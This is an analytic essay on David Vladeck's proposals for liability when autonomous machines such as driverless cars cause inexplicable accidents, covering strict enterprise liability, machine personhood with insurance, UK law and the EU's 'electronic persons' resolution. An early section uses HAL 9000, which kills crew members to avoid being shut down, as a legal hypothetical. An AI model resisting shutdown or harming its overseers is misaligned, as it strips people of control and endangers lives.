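# David Vladeck on legal personhood and self-insurance for autonomous machines

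## The accidents Vladeck had in mind and his main proposal

David Vladeck is an American law professor who has proposed rules for deciding who pays when an autonomous machine injures someone. He teaches civil procedure at Georgetown University. Before joining the full-time faculty in 2002, he spent more than 25 years at the Public Citizen Litigation Group, a public interest law firm, the last ten as its director, according to Georgetown Law. In 2009 he took leave to run the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that pursues fraud and unfair business practices. His proposal borrows a doctrine that the FTC uses against groups of fraudulent companies.

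Vladeck made the proposal in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), an essay for a *Washington Law Review* symposium on artificial intelligence. He was asked what liability rules society should adopt for artificially intelligent machines. His main example was the driverless car, which Google was then testing on public roads with a human in the driver's seat who mostly had nothing to do.

A legal person is a human, or an entity such as a corporation, that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. An agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal often has to pay for harm that the agent does on the job. Products liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault.

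Vladeck thinks existing law can handle most accidents involving autonomous machines. The sophisticated machines of 2014 were still tools in his view, because one could trace their actions to the people who designed and programmed them. Patients had brought many lawsuits over surgical robots, for instance, but nobody had claimed that the robot itself was liable. He sees no reason to treat a driverless car differently if a sensor fails or the design is poor, except perhaps to hold it to a higher standard than a human driver. He worries instead about accidents that are "wholly untraceable" to any human act.

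### HAL and the missing principal

His model for such an accident is HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL operates under the nominal command of two astronauts, Dave and Frank. When they plan to shut it down, HAL severs Frank's oxygen hose, turns off life support for three crew members in suspended animation and refuses to let Dave back on board. Vladeck asks whom Dave could sue if he got home and demanded compensation for the four deaths.

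Normally HAL's principal would be liable, but a principal answers only for what an agent does within the job. An employee who pursues purposes unrelated to the employer's, which lawyers call a "frolic and detour", is not acting as an agent while doing so. HAL defied its instructions and killed the people it worked for, so it had at least arguably stopped being anyone's agent. This is what Vladeck means by a machine without a principal. Dave cannot sue HAL either. In a 1984 case about a robotic pitching machine, a federal appeals court remarked that "robots cannot be sued", and that remains true unless the law makes the machine a legal person.

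If HAL killed because of bad programming, its creators would be liable under ordinary law. Vladeck instead asks the reader to suppose that the killings were an unforeseen by-product of teaching a machine to think. He adds in a footnote that the machine's programming must only leave open how it will act in some situations, so that it has to learn how to decide. This is a much lower requirement than being able to choose to break a rule, which he says is not needed, and a car that has learned from experience when to brake could meet it.

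The agency argument has a weakness, though. Benny Chan, a lawyer whose article *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) builds on Vladeck's essay, quotes a standard American definition of agency that requires the agent to consent to act for the principal. It is hard to see how a machine could consent, so on a strict reading HAL was never an agent and had no such status to lose. Vladeck partly avoids this problem by calling today's machines "agents or instruments". If HAL was always an instrument, the obvious question is whether the people who released it should pay for what it did, which is roughly where Vladeck ends up anyway.

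Lawyers are now asking a version of the HAL question about AI agents, in the software sense of programs that carry out tasks on their own. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the concern that negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, may be inadequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

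### How many such accidents there might be

Vladeck concedes that the accidents he has in mind may turn out to be "the null set", because courts can sometimes hold a manufacturer liable without finding a specific defect. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), they can infer a defect from the accident. His example is a group of Toyota and Lexus cars whose drivers reported sudden acceleration that they could not stop. Engineers searched exhaustively and never identified the cause, but Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints that were similar in many ways. The company settled the owners' claims for economic loss for $1.3 billion, and an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in an injury case even though the plaintiffs could not isolate what had gone wrong. If accidents that fit a pattern like this are excluded, only rare, one-off accidents remain.

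Casey (2019) goes further in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, arguing that new liability regimes are unnecessary because modern machines keep detailed records of their accidents, and courts can infer fault from those records without finding the faulty line of code. Casey's case study is a December 2017 collision in San Francisco involving a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The car began to change lanes at twelve miles per hour, then returned to its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car had driven itself negligently.

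For ordinary crashes Casey seems to be right, and the record of robotaxis since then mostly supports him. The newsletter Changing Lanes recounts in *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* that the Austin school district documented at least 25 occasions in the 2025–26 school year when Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo patched the software in December 2025, but the violations continued into the new year, so the first repair evidently did not work. Even so, nobody could call a fault recorded that many times inexplicable. But a plaintiff may have to prove that a reasonable engineer could have built a car that would have acted differently, and a log of what the car did does not show that.

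### Mrs. Arnold and the car that braked gently

Vladeck adapts his example from a real case, *Arnold v. Reuther* (1957). The plaintiff, Mrs. Arnold, hurried across Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and Mr. Reuther hit her with his car while turning left. A Louisiana appeals court found for Reuther, reasoning that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react. Vladeck replaces Reuther's car with a driverless one.

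If the industry standard is that a car should avoid a person it detects 12 feet away, and this car hit Mrs. Arnold even though its sensors could detect her at 15 feet, she will probably win. If the standard is instead 15 feet and the sensors detected her only at 12, her case is doubtful, because most driverless cars, perhaps all of them, would have hit her too.

In the most important version, the designers have programmed the car to avoid striking a human at all costs. Mrs. Arnold darts out. The car can swerve into a brick wall, which would put its passengers at some risk, though the engineers have judged the car sturdy enough to take the impact. Or it can brake hard, which might not stop it in time and might cause a collision with the car behind. Instead, it brakes gently, avoids both the wall and the car behind, and injures Mrs. Arnold.

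She might first think of a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product departs from its maker's own specifications. Vladeck rules this out too quickly, in one sentence, because the car's mechanical features worked perfectly. The definition he quotes elsewhere in the essay, from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (an influential summary of American injury law), covers any product that "departs from its intended design", and the designers did not intend gentle braking. A court could answer that every car of the model runs the same software, so any flaw lies in the design and not in one badly made car. That answer is probably good, but Vladeck does not give it, and a competent plaintiff's lawyer would at least try the claim.

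That leaves a claim that the design was defective, for which American states use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can apply this test to a ladder, but they are unlikely to have settled expectations about how a car should choose between a pedestrian, a wall and the vehicle behind. The expectations people do have conflict. In an article from the USC Gould School of Law, the legal scholar Gregory Keating observes that after an accident people seem to demand more of the humans involved than of the autonomous vehicle, yet in general they think driverless cars must be much safer than cars with drivers.

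The risk-utility test would be even harder for Mrs. Arnold to meet. She would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at a cost proportionate to the harm avoided. Vladeck thinks she would need an engineer to prove that the change was feasible and probably an economist to prove that it was worth the money, and both would have to contend with the manufacturer's experts. Even then, the jurors might think the car behaved sensibly, since it reduced the harm to her while protecting its passengers. She also can't argue that a human driver would have been the better design, because human-driven cars in the United States had more than 5.3 million crashes in 2011 and killed about 32,000 people. The alternative she wants is the car the engineers believed they had built, so to win she would have to explain how to make a machine that learns stick to its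 instructions.

### Strict liability for safe machines

Vladeck proposes strict liability, "completely uncoupled from notions of fault", for this select group of accidents. He cannot defend it on the traditional ground that the activity is unusually dangerous, which is why American courts impose strict liability on blasting, because driverless cars are likely to be much safer than the cars they replace. He also wants to avoid what is usually called strict products liability, since that would bring back the risk-utility test and with it Mrs. Arnold's difficulties. Casey shares the diagnosis and calls strict products liability a "zombie regime", because in practice a plaintiff who alleges a bad design has to show something very like fault. But he concludes that courts should stay with fault and get better at inferring it.

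Vladeck gives four policy reasons for the proposal. The most basic is that it is unfair for people injured through no fault of their own to bear the loss just because nobody can explain the accident. Second, the car's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through the price over all their customers, who benefit from the safer product. Third, strict liability would save the expense of litigating fault where nobody can establish it. Vladeck speculates that Toyota may have settled because trying each case would have cost more than paying. Finally, he thinks a predictable rule would encourage innovation better than an uncertain search for someone to blame.

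Some of these reasons are better than others. The fairness argument is attractive in general, but it fits Mrs. Arnold badly because she ran into the road without looking. The ability to pay would justify strict liability for every accident with a driverless car, so it is no reason to single out the inexplicable ones, as Vladeck does.

The saving in legal costs depends on how a court decides that an accident is inexplicable. Chan objects to a related scheme for medical AI, in which experts would first have to rule out a hardware failure, because that step could be slow and expensive. Vladeck's plan could avoid this problem if courts let a plaintiff plead that the car was defective or, alternatively, that the accident was inexplicable, since the makers would owe her money in either case. The makers would still dispute whether the car had done what it should, and that could easily cost as much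 as a dispute over defects.

### Who pays, and for whose part

Under existing law the main defendant would be the car's manufacturer, which sets the price and can build an insurance premium into it. Vladeck has two worries about making the manufacturer pay for everything. First, the parts most prone to undetectable failure are likely to be the driving software, the radar and laser sensors and the computers, which other companies may have made. The manufacturer could not recover the money from those companies, because it would need evidence of a defect in the component, and in these cases there is none. Second, if those companies never pay, they have less reason to improve their products. But he notes that if computing keeps getting cheaper, software will be a shrinking share of the car's cost and the manufacturer will be increasingly able to pay.

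Making the owner pay seems unfair to Vladeck, since the owner did nothing to cause the accident, though he allows that premiums might be so low that compulsory owner's insurance would be easiest for everyone. He also considers having the car itself pay, which would require the law to make it a legal person with its own insurance. But his main proposal is to make all the firms that built the car pay, through a variation on common enterprise liability.

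In its original form, the doctrine deals with fraud. If a swindler runs one business through a confusing set of related companies, a court that recognizes this can hold each company liable for what the others did. The victims can then collect the full amount from any of them. Judges look for signs that the companies are not really separate, such as common control, shared offices and officers, mixed funds and joint advertising.

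Vladeck makes two changes, which he admits add up to a substantial deviation. First, the firms would only have to work toward a common end, in this case designing, programming and building a driverless car, rather than operate as one business. Second, the law would infer liability to protect a blameless victim, without requiring that anyone had done anything wrong.

In the fraud cases, joint liability makes sense because the companies are in substance a single wrongdoer. A sensor maker that sells to a car company at arm's length has no common control or shared funds with it, and by assumption neither firm is a wrongdoer. Vladeck keeps only the doctrine's remedy, under which each firm can have to pay the whole loss, so the justification has to come from his four policy reasons. He also gives no formula for dividing the loss among the firms once the victim has her money, so a small supplier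 might not know in advance what share it would bear.

Vladeck distinguishes his idea from another sense of "enterprise liability," in which competing firms in a hazardous industry share the cost when nobody can tell whose product did the damage. A 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps is an example. With a driverless car, everyone knows whose product it was but not what went wrong inside it, if anything did.

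### Insurance by court order

Vladeck calls the result "court-compelled insurance", though it need not involve an insurer. A court orders the firms to compensate the victim. The firms expect such orders occasionally and raise their prices slightly, so every car buyer in effect pays a small premium toward compensating the few who are injured.

He insists that his plan differs from no-fault insurance, in which compulsory cover replaces the injured person's right to sue. Under his plan, the victim still sues and a judge still decides the case. American states adopted no-fault schemes for cars in the 1970s and 1980s in the hope of lower premiums. He thinks these schemes have not worked as planned, but that driverless cars could revive interest in them.

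The parallel Vladeck draws with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 is therefore slightly odd. The act put a tax on vaccine sales, and the money goes into a fund that compensates children for injuries from certain vaccines. Families do not have to prove fault, and they can still sue the manufacturer if they find the award inadequate. As in Vladeck's plan, an industry pays for injuries whether or not any company was careless. But the vaccine program is a no-fault scheme, which he says he is not proposing. It is also funded by a tax that the companies know in advance, whereas his car makers would find out what they owed when they lost in court.

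### From cars to hospitals

The fullest adaptation of the idea is Chan's proposal for medicine, under which the law would treat physicians, hospitals and the manufacturers of clinical AI systems as a common enterprise and hold them strictly liable when such a system harms a patient. Everyone in Vladeck's enterprise helped make the car, but Chan also includes the people who use the machine, partly because they benefit from it and partly because they can make it safer. A hospital, for example, can train its staff, double-check for weak points and collect reports of errors.

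Chan's purpose also differs from Vladeck's. Vladeck wants to compensate the victims of a small class of accidents that nobody can explain, and it is not obvious how extra care could prevent them. Chan starts from the much more common problem that a patient may be unable to show who was at fault for an injury, because clinical AI is complex and opaque and several parties share responsibility for using it. In that setting, strict liability gives everyone involved a strong incentive to be careful. Chan also notes that technology companies usually carry professional insurance that covers financial loss but not bodily injury, and that few insurers at the time were willing to add cover for bodily injury. A software supplier in Vladeck's enterprise could have the same difficulty getting insured.

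Among other writers on medical AI, Schweikart (2021) had already listed common enterprise liability, along with personhood for the AI, as a way injury law might evolve. Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of MedTech*, considers it for adaptive and opaque medical systems. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects that strict enterprise liability proposals stretch the principles of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) too far. The objection has some force against Vladeck, under whose version a court would treat independent firms as a common enterprise and make them pay for a wrong that none of them committed.

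The older law still applies to cars. The United States has no federal liability rule that overrides the states' own, and people injured by self-driving vehicles still bring product liability claims under state law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*. To win such a claim, Mrs. Arnold would still need to prove a defect.

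## The car as a legal person that carries its own insurance

Vladeck's other idea is to treat the car as a legal person that pays through its own insurance. He gives it only a few sentences in the body of his essay, the main ones just before the conclusion, and puts the practical details in a footnote.

The law would first declare the car a legal person, so that someone like Mrs. Arnold could sue it. The car has no money to pay her, so Vladeck also imagines a state law that bars anyone from selling a driverless car without insurance "sufficient to address any likely issue of liability". A pool of the manufacturer, its suppliers and the buyer might obtain the policy, but the car itself would be the policyholder. It could not operate without valid cover, and it might need a "kill switch" that disables it if the policy lapses.

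If the car then injured someone and nobody could explain why, the victim would sue the car, and its insurer would presumably pay. Personhood would also solve the HAL problem, at least in theory, because a machine that is nobody's agent would itself become a principal that the victim could sue.

### How the idea relates to strict liability

Vladeck offers both strict liability and personhood as ways to handle inexplicable accidents, but he clearly prefers strict liability. He calls it "my proposal" and describes personhood as "one other possible solution".

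The contrast is slightly misleading, because holding the car itself liable also depends on strict liability. When Vladeck asks who should bear the cost of these accidents, he has already assumed that the courts will adopt strict liability, and his candidates include the car, the owner, the manufacturer and the programmers. A legal person normally owes damages only if it has done something wrong, and Vladeck himself thinks the car that braked gently made "an objectively reasonable choice". If Mrs. Arnold had to prove that the car was negligent, she would probably lose. The choice is therefore whether the makers or the car should pay regardless of fault.

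Vladeck gives two reasons to consider treating the car as a legal person. First, it avoids the "legal fiction" of making the creators pay when nothing suggests they did anything wrong. This isn't much of an advantage, since treating a car as a person is also a legal fiction, and arguably a bigger one. Second, more people, including the owner, would help fund the insurance, which he thinks "may be more fair".

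But owners also contribute under his main proposal, through the price of the car. The proposals differ in who bears the risk of a bad estimate. If a manufacturer sets its price expecting one accident a year and there are five, it has to cover the extra cost itself. An insurer can raise the next year's premium, which whoever owns the car by then may have to help pay.

### The corporation and the trustee

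Vladeck thinks treating cars as legal persons might not require an upheaval, because the law already treats corporations as persons. Michalski (2018) traces part of that history in *How to Sue a Robot*. In 1809 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "certainly not a citizen", so judges looked at the citizenship of its owners to decide whether a federal court could hear a dispute between citizens of different states. By 1844 the Court was treating a corporation as a citizen of the state that had created it. Robots are still property, and anyone they harm has to sue the owner, but Michalski thinks their legal status might change in a similar way.

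The financial side of the analogy is weaker. Vladeck asks the reader to imagine the machine as a corporation whose capital is the income it earns or its own value. A family car earns nothing, and its value is small next to a serious injury claim, especially after a crash. A robotaxi earns fares, but the company that owns it keeps them. For the car to pay victims out of its fares, the law would have to let it own money, and somebody would have to decide how much it keeps. Vladeck does not discuss these problems and moves straight on to insurance, which makes them less important.

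Vladeck credits the idea of machine personhood to Lawrence Solum, a Georgetown colleague who suggested it in a 1992 law review article. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for the benefit of others. One objection is that a trustee who invests carelessly must cover the loss, and an AI has no assets. Solum replied that the AI could buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human trustee would pay. If it could insure against its own carelessness at a reasonable cost, it could in practice take on both the duty and the liability. Vladeck's insured car would meet its liabilities in essentially the same way.

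Solum also mentioned that insurance may not be available for intentional wrongdoing, a limit that Vladeck does not repeat. Solum could set this aside because a simple trust-management program is incapable of stealing, though he noted that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. The limit is harder for Vladeck to set aside because he introduces the problem with HAL, which plans its killings. If a court regarded those killings as intentional, a policy on HAL might pay nothing. The gently braking car is a much better candidate for insurance than HAL.

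### Two meanings of self-insurance

Vladeck writes that the car's new status would bring "the burden of self-insurance", which is a confusing term. In insurance, to self-insure ordinarily means to go without a policy and pay losses from one's own funds. Changing Lanes uses the word in this sense when it lists "insurance or self-insurance" among the requirements for a permit to run driverless vehicles in Texas, under rules due to take full effect in May 2026.

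A car that self-insured in the ordinary sense would need a lot of its own money to cover claims. Vladeck's car instead has an insurance policy, which other people may pay for and which can lapse. By self-insurance he evidently means only that the car has its own liability cover, since elsewhere he asks whether the law should require it "to insure itself against liability". He comes close to the ordinary meaning only when he mentions a machine with capital of its own.

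### What the cover would cost and where it would run out

An invented example shows how little difference there might be in a normal year. Suppose 100,000 driverless cars have two inexplicable accidents a year, with an average loss of $1.5 million. The total is $3 million, or $30 per car. If the makers are strictly liable, they can add $30 to the price for each year they expect the car to last. If the car has its own policy with no upper limit, the premium is $30 a year. (Both figures leave out the insurer's expenses and profit, which the makers would also have to pay if they bought insurance.)

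Suppose a victim wins a judgment of $5 million, and the car's policy pays at most $1 million. Makers who are jointly liable as a common enterprise owe the whole $5 million. If the car alone is liable, she gets $1 million from the insurer and whatever the damaged car sells for, which leaves about $4 million unpaid.

The limit would also lower the premium by at least $10 per car, to $20 or less, because the insurer could never pay more than $2 million for two accidents. That saving would come from paying victims less.

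A higher limit would fix most of this for a few dollars a year, so much depends on what Vladeck means by "any likely issue of liability", but he gives no figure. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 US states now regulate how much liability cover a driverless car must have, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. California's minimum would just cover the hypothetical $5 million judgment, while Arkansas's would leave $4.25 million unpaid if the victim could sue only the car.

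The example also treats the accidents as unrelated, although all the cars may run the same software. Keating, interviewed in Puro's *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?* (2026), has noticed insurers retreating from AI-related cover because one flaw could cause many losses at once. If a shared fault caused 200 accidents in a year instead of two, the cost would rise from $30 to $3,000 per car. But 200 similar accidents would form a pattern, like Toyota's sudden acceleration, so the victims could probably use ordinary products liability law. The danger is therefore more serious for insurers of driverless cars in general than for those covering only Vladeck's small class of accidents.

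Vladeck does not say who would cover a shortfall or whether the makers would stay liable alongside the car. Presumably they would still be liable for defects, since he wants existing law to keep governing those. They would then have a reason to call every accident inexplicable, because the car's insurer would pay instead of them. If they stayed liable for the inexplicable accidents too, Mrs. Arnold's lawyer would sue them and largely ignore the car.

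A corporation that is sued has directors who can hire a lawyer or accept a settlement, but a car has no one to do this. Solum had already asked how an AI trustee would know when to settle, or when its lawyers were wasting the trust's money. His suggestions included bringing in a human trustee for the duration of the case, letting the AI rely on its lawyers' advice, and having a court appoint a guardian for it.

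If a car were sued, its insurer would probably run the defense, as liability insurers usually do. This would work well enough for small claims. But when a claim might exceed the policy limit, a human policyholder with a house to lose will press the insurer to settle within that limit. The car has nothing to lose, so the insurer could risk a trial with less resistance.

### What personhood adds to insurance

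In 2014, Quartz described a similar idea from the lawyer John Frank Weaver, who wanted the car to become "a separate insurable being". In Weaver's example, a driverless car swerves to avoid a deer and hits another car, as a good human driver would have done. Weaver thinks the car should be liable, not its maker. Victims might get their money faster, and owners would have protection from frivolous lawsuits. Brian Sherwood Jones, a design consultant, replied that it is nonsense to call an accident the robot's fault, and that failing to assign liability to people would lead to "mass evasion of responsibility".

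Jones is right about the danger if the car's policy replaces everyone else's liability. If the policy only pays first, nobody escapes liability. But then it's hard to see why the car needs to be a legal person, because an insurer can pay quickly whether or not the car is one.

A victim may be able to sue the car even if it is not a legal person. Vladeck points out that a court was not completely accurate when it remarked that "robots cannot be sued". A robot cannot be a defendant in the way a person can, but he argues that a plaintiff could bring an action *in rem*, a lawsuit against a thing, precisely because the robot is an object. Solum mentions that a court applying maritime law can find a ship "guilty".

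Vladeck may be too confident here, since Mrs. Arnold would still need some rule that gave her a claim on the car. Even then, she could normally recover no more than the car was worth. Michalski proposes new procedural rules for robots that would borrow selectively from the rules for existing kinds of defendant. They include a form of court jurisdiction called *in robotam*. A legislature could adopt something like this without giving robots all the rights and duties of a corporation.

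Britain has built most of Vladeck's insurance scheme without making the car a person. Under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since April 2021, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The Act allows a cap on payments for property damage but sets none for death or injury. A policy can exclude an insured person's own losses if that person made forbidden changes to the software or neglected a safety-critical update. If the same misconduct injures a bystander, the insurer must pay the bystander and can then try to recover the money from the person responsible.

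Mrs. Arnold would do fairly well under this law. The car hit her while driving itself, so its insurer would owe her compensation, though a court would reduce the amount because she ran into the road. To work out the reduction, the Act treats the car's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault, which is also a fiction, but a much smaller one than personhood.

After paying her, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to her, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car. If nobody can show a defect, the insurer will usually have to recover the loss through premiums. The people who buy insurance for driverless cars therefore bear the cost of an inexplicable accident, roughly as they would if the car held the policy. The main difference is that under Vladeck's pool, the manufacturer and suppliers might also have to contribute.

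Keating describes a model, borrowed from English law proposals, in which all self-driving cars would "carry their own insurance" and the law would impute responsibility to the insurer. Puro explains that the cars could then be legally liable. The 2018 Act stops short of this by making the insurer directly liable instead of the car.

The Act does have a gap that Vladeck's kill switch would help to close. If a private owner has let the insurance lapse, there is no insurer to pay. The Act makes the owner liable in the insurer's place only if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public bodies' vehicles are. If cars could not start without valid cover, there would be fewer uninsured accidents. But a legislature could require a kill switch in any car, whether or not the law treated the car as a person.

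### Robotaxis in 2026

In another footnote, Vladeck guessed that private car ownership might become a relic, with companies or cities owning fleets of driverless cars and sending them out on request. This has partly happened. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) reports more than 20 million trips in total and hundreds of thousands of commercial rides a week.

Fleets make it simpler to decide who pays. According to Changing Lanes, Waymo accepts liability for the operation of its driving system and is the legal operator in every market, even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles fleet logistics. An injured rider has one company to deal with. In 2014 Quartz asked what company would ever take legal responsibility for every accident involving 100,000 self-driving cars it had sold, and suggested that companies could keep the cars and sell rides instead. Waymo does this. But its acceptance of liability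 is company policy, and as of spring 2026 no jurisdiction had formally made such acceptance a condition of a permit.

Insurers have adapted to this by covering the company. Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that Waymo's partnership with Allianz Partners for its planned European service includes motor fleet insurance and general and product liability programs. Insurance is also growing for other machines that are not legal persons. PYMNTS reports that the Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. Japan's Tokio Marine planned to start selling a policy in November 2026 that covers injuries to third parties and repairs to the robot, with premiums about 20% above those for conventional industrial cover.

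Other companies accept less responsibility than Waymo. Tesla's manual for its supervised self-driving system makes the human responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, and Changing Lanes notes that the company has not disclosed how it structures the insurance for its Austin robotaxis. In August 2025 Tesla lost a case over a 2019 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The jury blamed both the human driver and the system, so the accident was not inexplicable, but the case shows how large an award can be. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, more than eight times California's minimum cover, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. If the car had been the only defendant, with $5 million of insurance, the victims would have received very little of this.

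Personhood would appeal to a fleet owner because, if each robotaxi were a legal person and alone liable for its accidents, the company would pay little beyond the insurance premiums. A company can already attempt something similar by putting each car into a separate subsidiary with few assets, but common enterprise liability lets courts disregard such arrangements in fraud cases. Making every car a person could therefore give fleet owners the kind of protection that Vladeck's main proposal would take away.

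## The European Parliament's electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". The request is one clause in a long resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), and did not change the law. Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal but cannot force it to write one. The Commission does have to give reasons if it refuses, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained.

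Parliament wanted a directive, a type of EU law that each member state has to write into its own legislation. The directive would cover legal questions about robots and AI foreseeable within 10 to 15 years.

### Six options in paragraph 59

Paragraph 59 of the resolution lists six options for the Commission to study before drafting anything, and electronic persons come last. The first option is compulsory insurance, bought by producers or owners, for the categories of robot that need it. The scheme would be similar to car insurance, but Parliament notes elsewhere in the resolution that car insurance covers human mistakes, whereas robot insurance would have to allow for everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

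The second option is a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers. The clause is garbled, because it says the fund should "not only" serve this purpose but gives no other. The third option would allow the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user limited liability in return for paying into a fund or jointly buying insurance. The fourth leaves the Commission to decide whether all robots should share one fund or each category should have its own, and whether contributors should pay once or throughout the robot's life.

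Fifth, a registration number would link each robot to its fund in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limit on the fund's liability for property damage.

Parliament only then suggests "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The status might apply when a robot makes autonomous decisions or deals with other people independently.

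With these measures in place, personhood would add little. A robot with insurance, a fund, a registration number and backers whose liability is limited is already quite like a small company. Parliament also stated in paragraph 56 that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. In the annex, which sets out what it wanted in the directive, Parliament called for compulsory insurance and a fund but left electronic persons out of the liability rules, so the Commission could have accepted all of those rules without making any robot a person.

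### From Delvaux's draft to the final text

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament (MEP) from Luxembourg, wrote the first version for the Legal Affairs Committee. In May 2016, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations" and did not defer them to the long run. The final text drops the rights and keeps only the duty to pay for damage.

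Her draft also shows why the clause about the fund is garbled. Besides compensating victims, the fund was to handle investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. The MEPs cut this second purpose but forgot to cut the words "not only". Under the draft, a robot could have built up money of its own, rather like Vladeck's machine whose capital is the income it earns.

Another change may have made victims worse off. In the draft, the fund's size limited claims for property damage only, so an injured person could still claim in full. The final clause on limited liability is not restricted to property damage. Paragraph 52 says that a future law should not reduce compensation for injuries solely because a non-human agent caused them, but a manufacturer could argue, much more easily than under the draft, that its liability was limited because it had paid into the fund.

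The MEPs reversed Delvaux's position on how autonomy affects liability. She had written that the more a robot could learn or act by itself, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. In the final text, greater autonomy increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. The change is sensible because the draft would have rewarded companies for releasing machines they could not predict. The MEPs also weakened her demand for strict liability as the general rule. They asked the Commission to choose between that and a "risk management approach", which puts liability on whoever can best reduce the risk.

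Most of the retreat on personhood happened in committee. In October 2016 three MEPs proposed a recital warning that it might be too early for any liability framework for robots (European Parliament, *Amendment 1*, 2016). The recital was dropped, but by January 2017 the committee was describing electronic persons as a long-term possibility, according to its press release, reproduced in FIAMC's *Robots*. The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Robohub, *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017).

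The full Parliament passed the resolution, probably by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Those figures appear in both the press release issued that day, the European Parliament's *Robots et intelligence artificielle* (2017), and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. Parliament's legislative database, in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, and *Delvaux report adopted*, from the advocacy site Genethique, gives 313 to 285, also with 20 abstentions. These two counts may belong to votes on particular passages, because the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll calls on the report, and only the last was on the resolution as a whole.

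### How close this is to Vladeck

Both schemes attach a fund to a machine and let several parties contribute to it. The resolution also addresses Vladeck's concern about harm that nobody can trace to "a specific human actor". But there is no evidence that he influenced it. Its footnotes cite EU legislation, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Schuman Declaration of 1950, and do not mention him. Solum had connected machine personhood with insurance long before Vladeck's proposal or the resolution.

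The main difference is that Vladeck's car has to carry insurance because it has become a person, while Parliament lists insurance and a fund as options that work without personhood. Parliament's arrangement is better because a legislature can adopt the useful parts and leave the rest. Its scheme is also much broader. Vladeck proposed his for a handful of inexplicable accidents, while paragraph 59 deals with damage caused by robots in general, including damage with an obvious human cause.

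Parliament departs furthest from Vladeck's preferred approach on limited liability. His main proposal could require each of the car's makers to pay the whole loss, whereas paragraph 59 could let them pay into a fund and owe no more than a fixed amount. This cap is the chief financial attraction of personhood for a manufacturer, and Parliament was willing to consider it without creating electronic persons.

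### The objections

*European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study the committee had commissioned, opposed electronic persons before the vote, calling the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Nevejans argued that a company can act in law only because there are humans behind it. She argued that electronic personhood would add complexity but achieve nothing if there were also a human behind the robot, and that without one the law would be treating a machine with no will or consciousness as an actor. She thought insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

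The first half of her argument goes too far. Companies have humans behind them and are still useful, because they separate the company's money from the owners'. An electronic person could do the same. But this separation would mostly benefit the robot's makers and owners, which is a stronger objection to electronic personhood than saying it would be pointless.

Nevejans also feared that personhood would bring rights, and asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot could demand a salary. Delvaux's draft invited this objection by mentioning rights and payments to robots. But a legislature can choose which rights a legal person has, and companies, for example, have no right to retire, so the objection has little force against the final text.

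Some of the edits match her advice, and the MEPs may have followed it on everything except the clause itself. She wanted to ban the expression "robots' liability", and the final resolution mostly refers to liability for damage caused by robots, although the old wording survives in the annex. The resolution also drops a passage she criticized about holding a machine "partly or entirely" responsible.

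She also raised the practical problem that, if autonomous robots had their own liability rules, each case might have to begin with experts arguing about whether the robot was autonomous enough. Vladeck's plan has a similar weakness, because it covers only inexplicable accidents.

In April 2018 a group of experts, 162 according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, sent the Commission an open letter against electronic persons. They argued that none of the available legal models fitted robots, because treating robots like human beings would give them human rights, and companies and trusts both depend on humans to run them. They also thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

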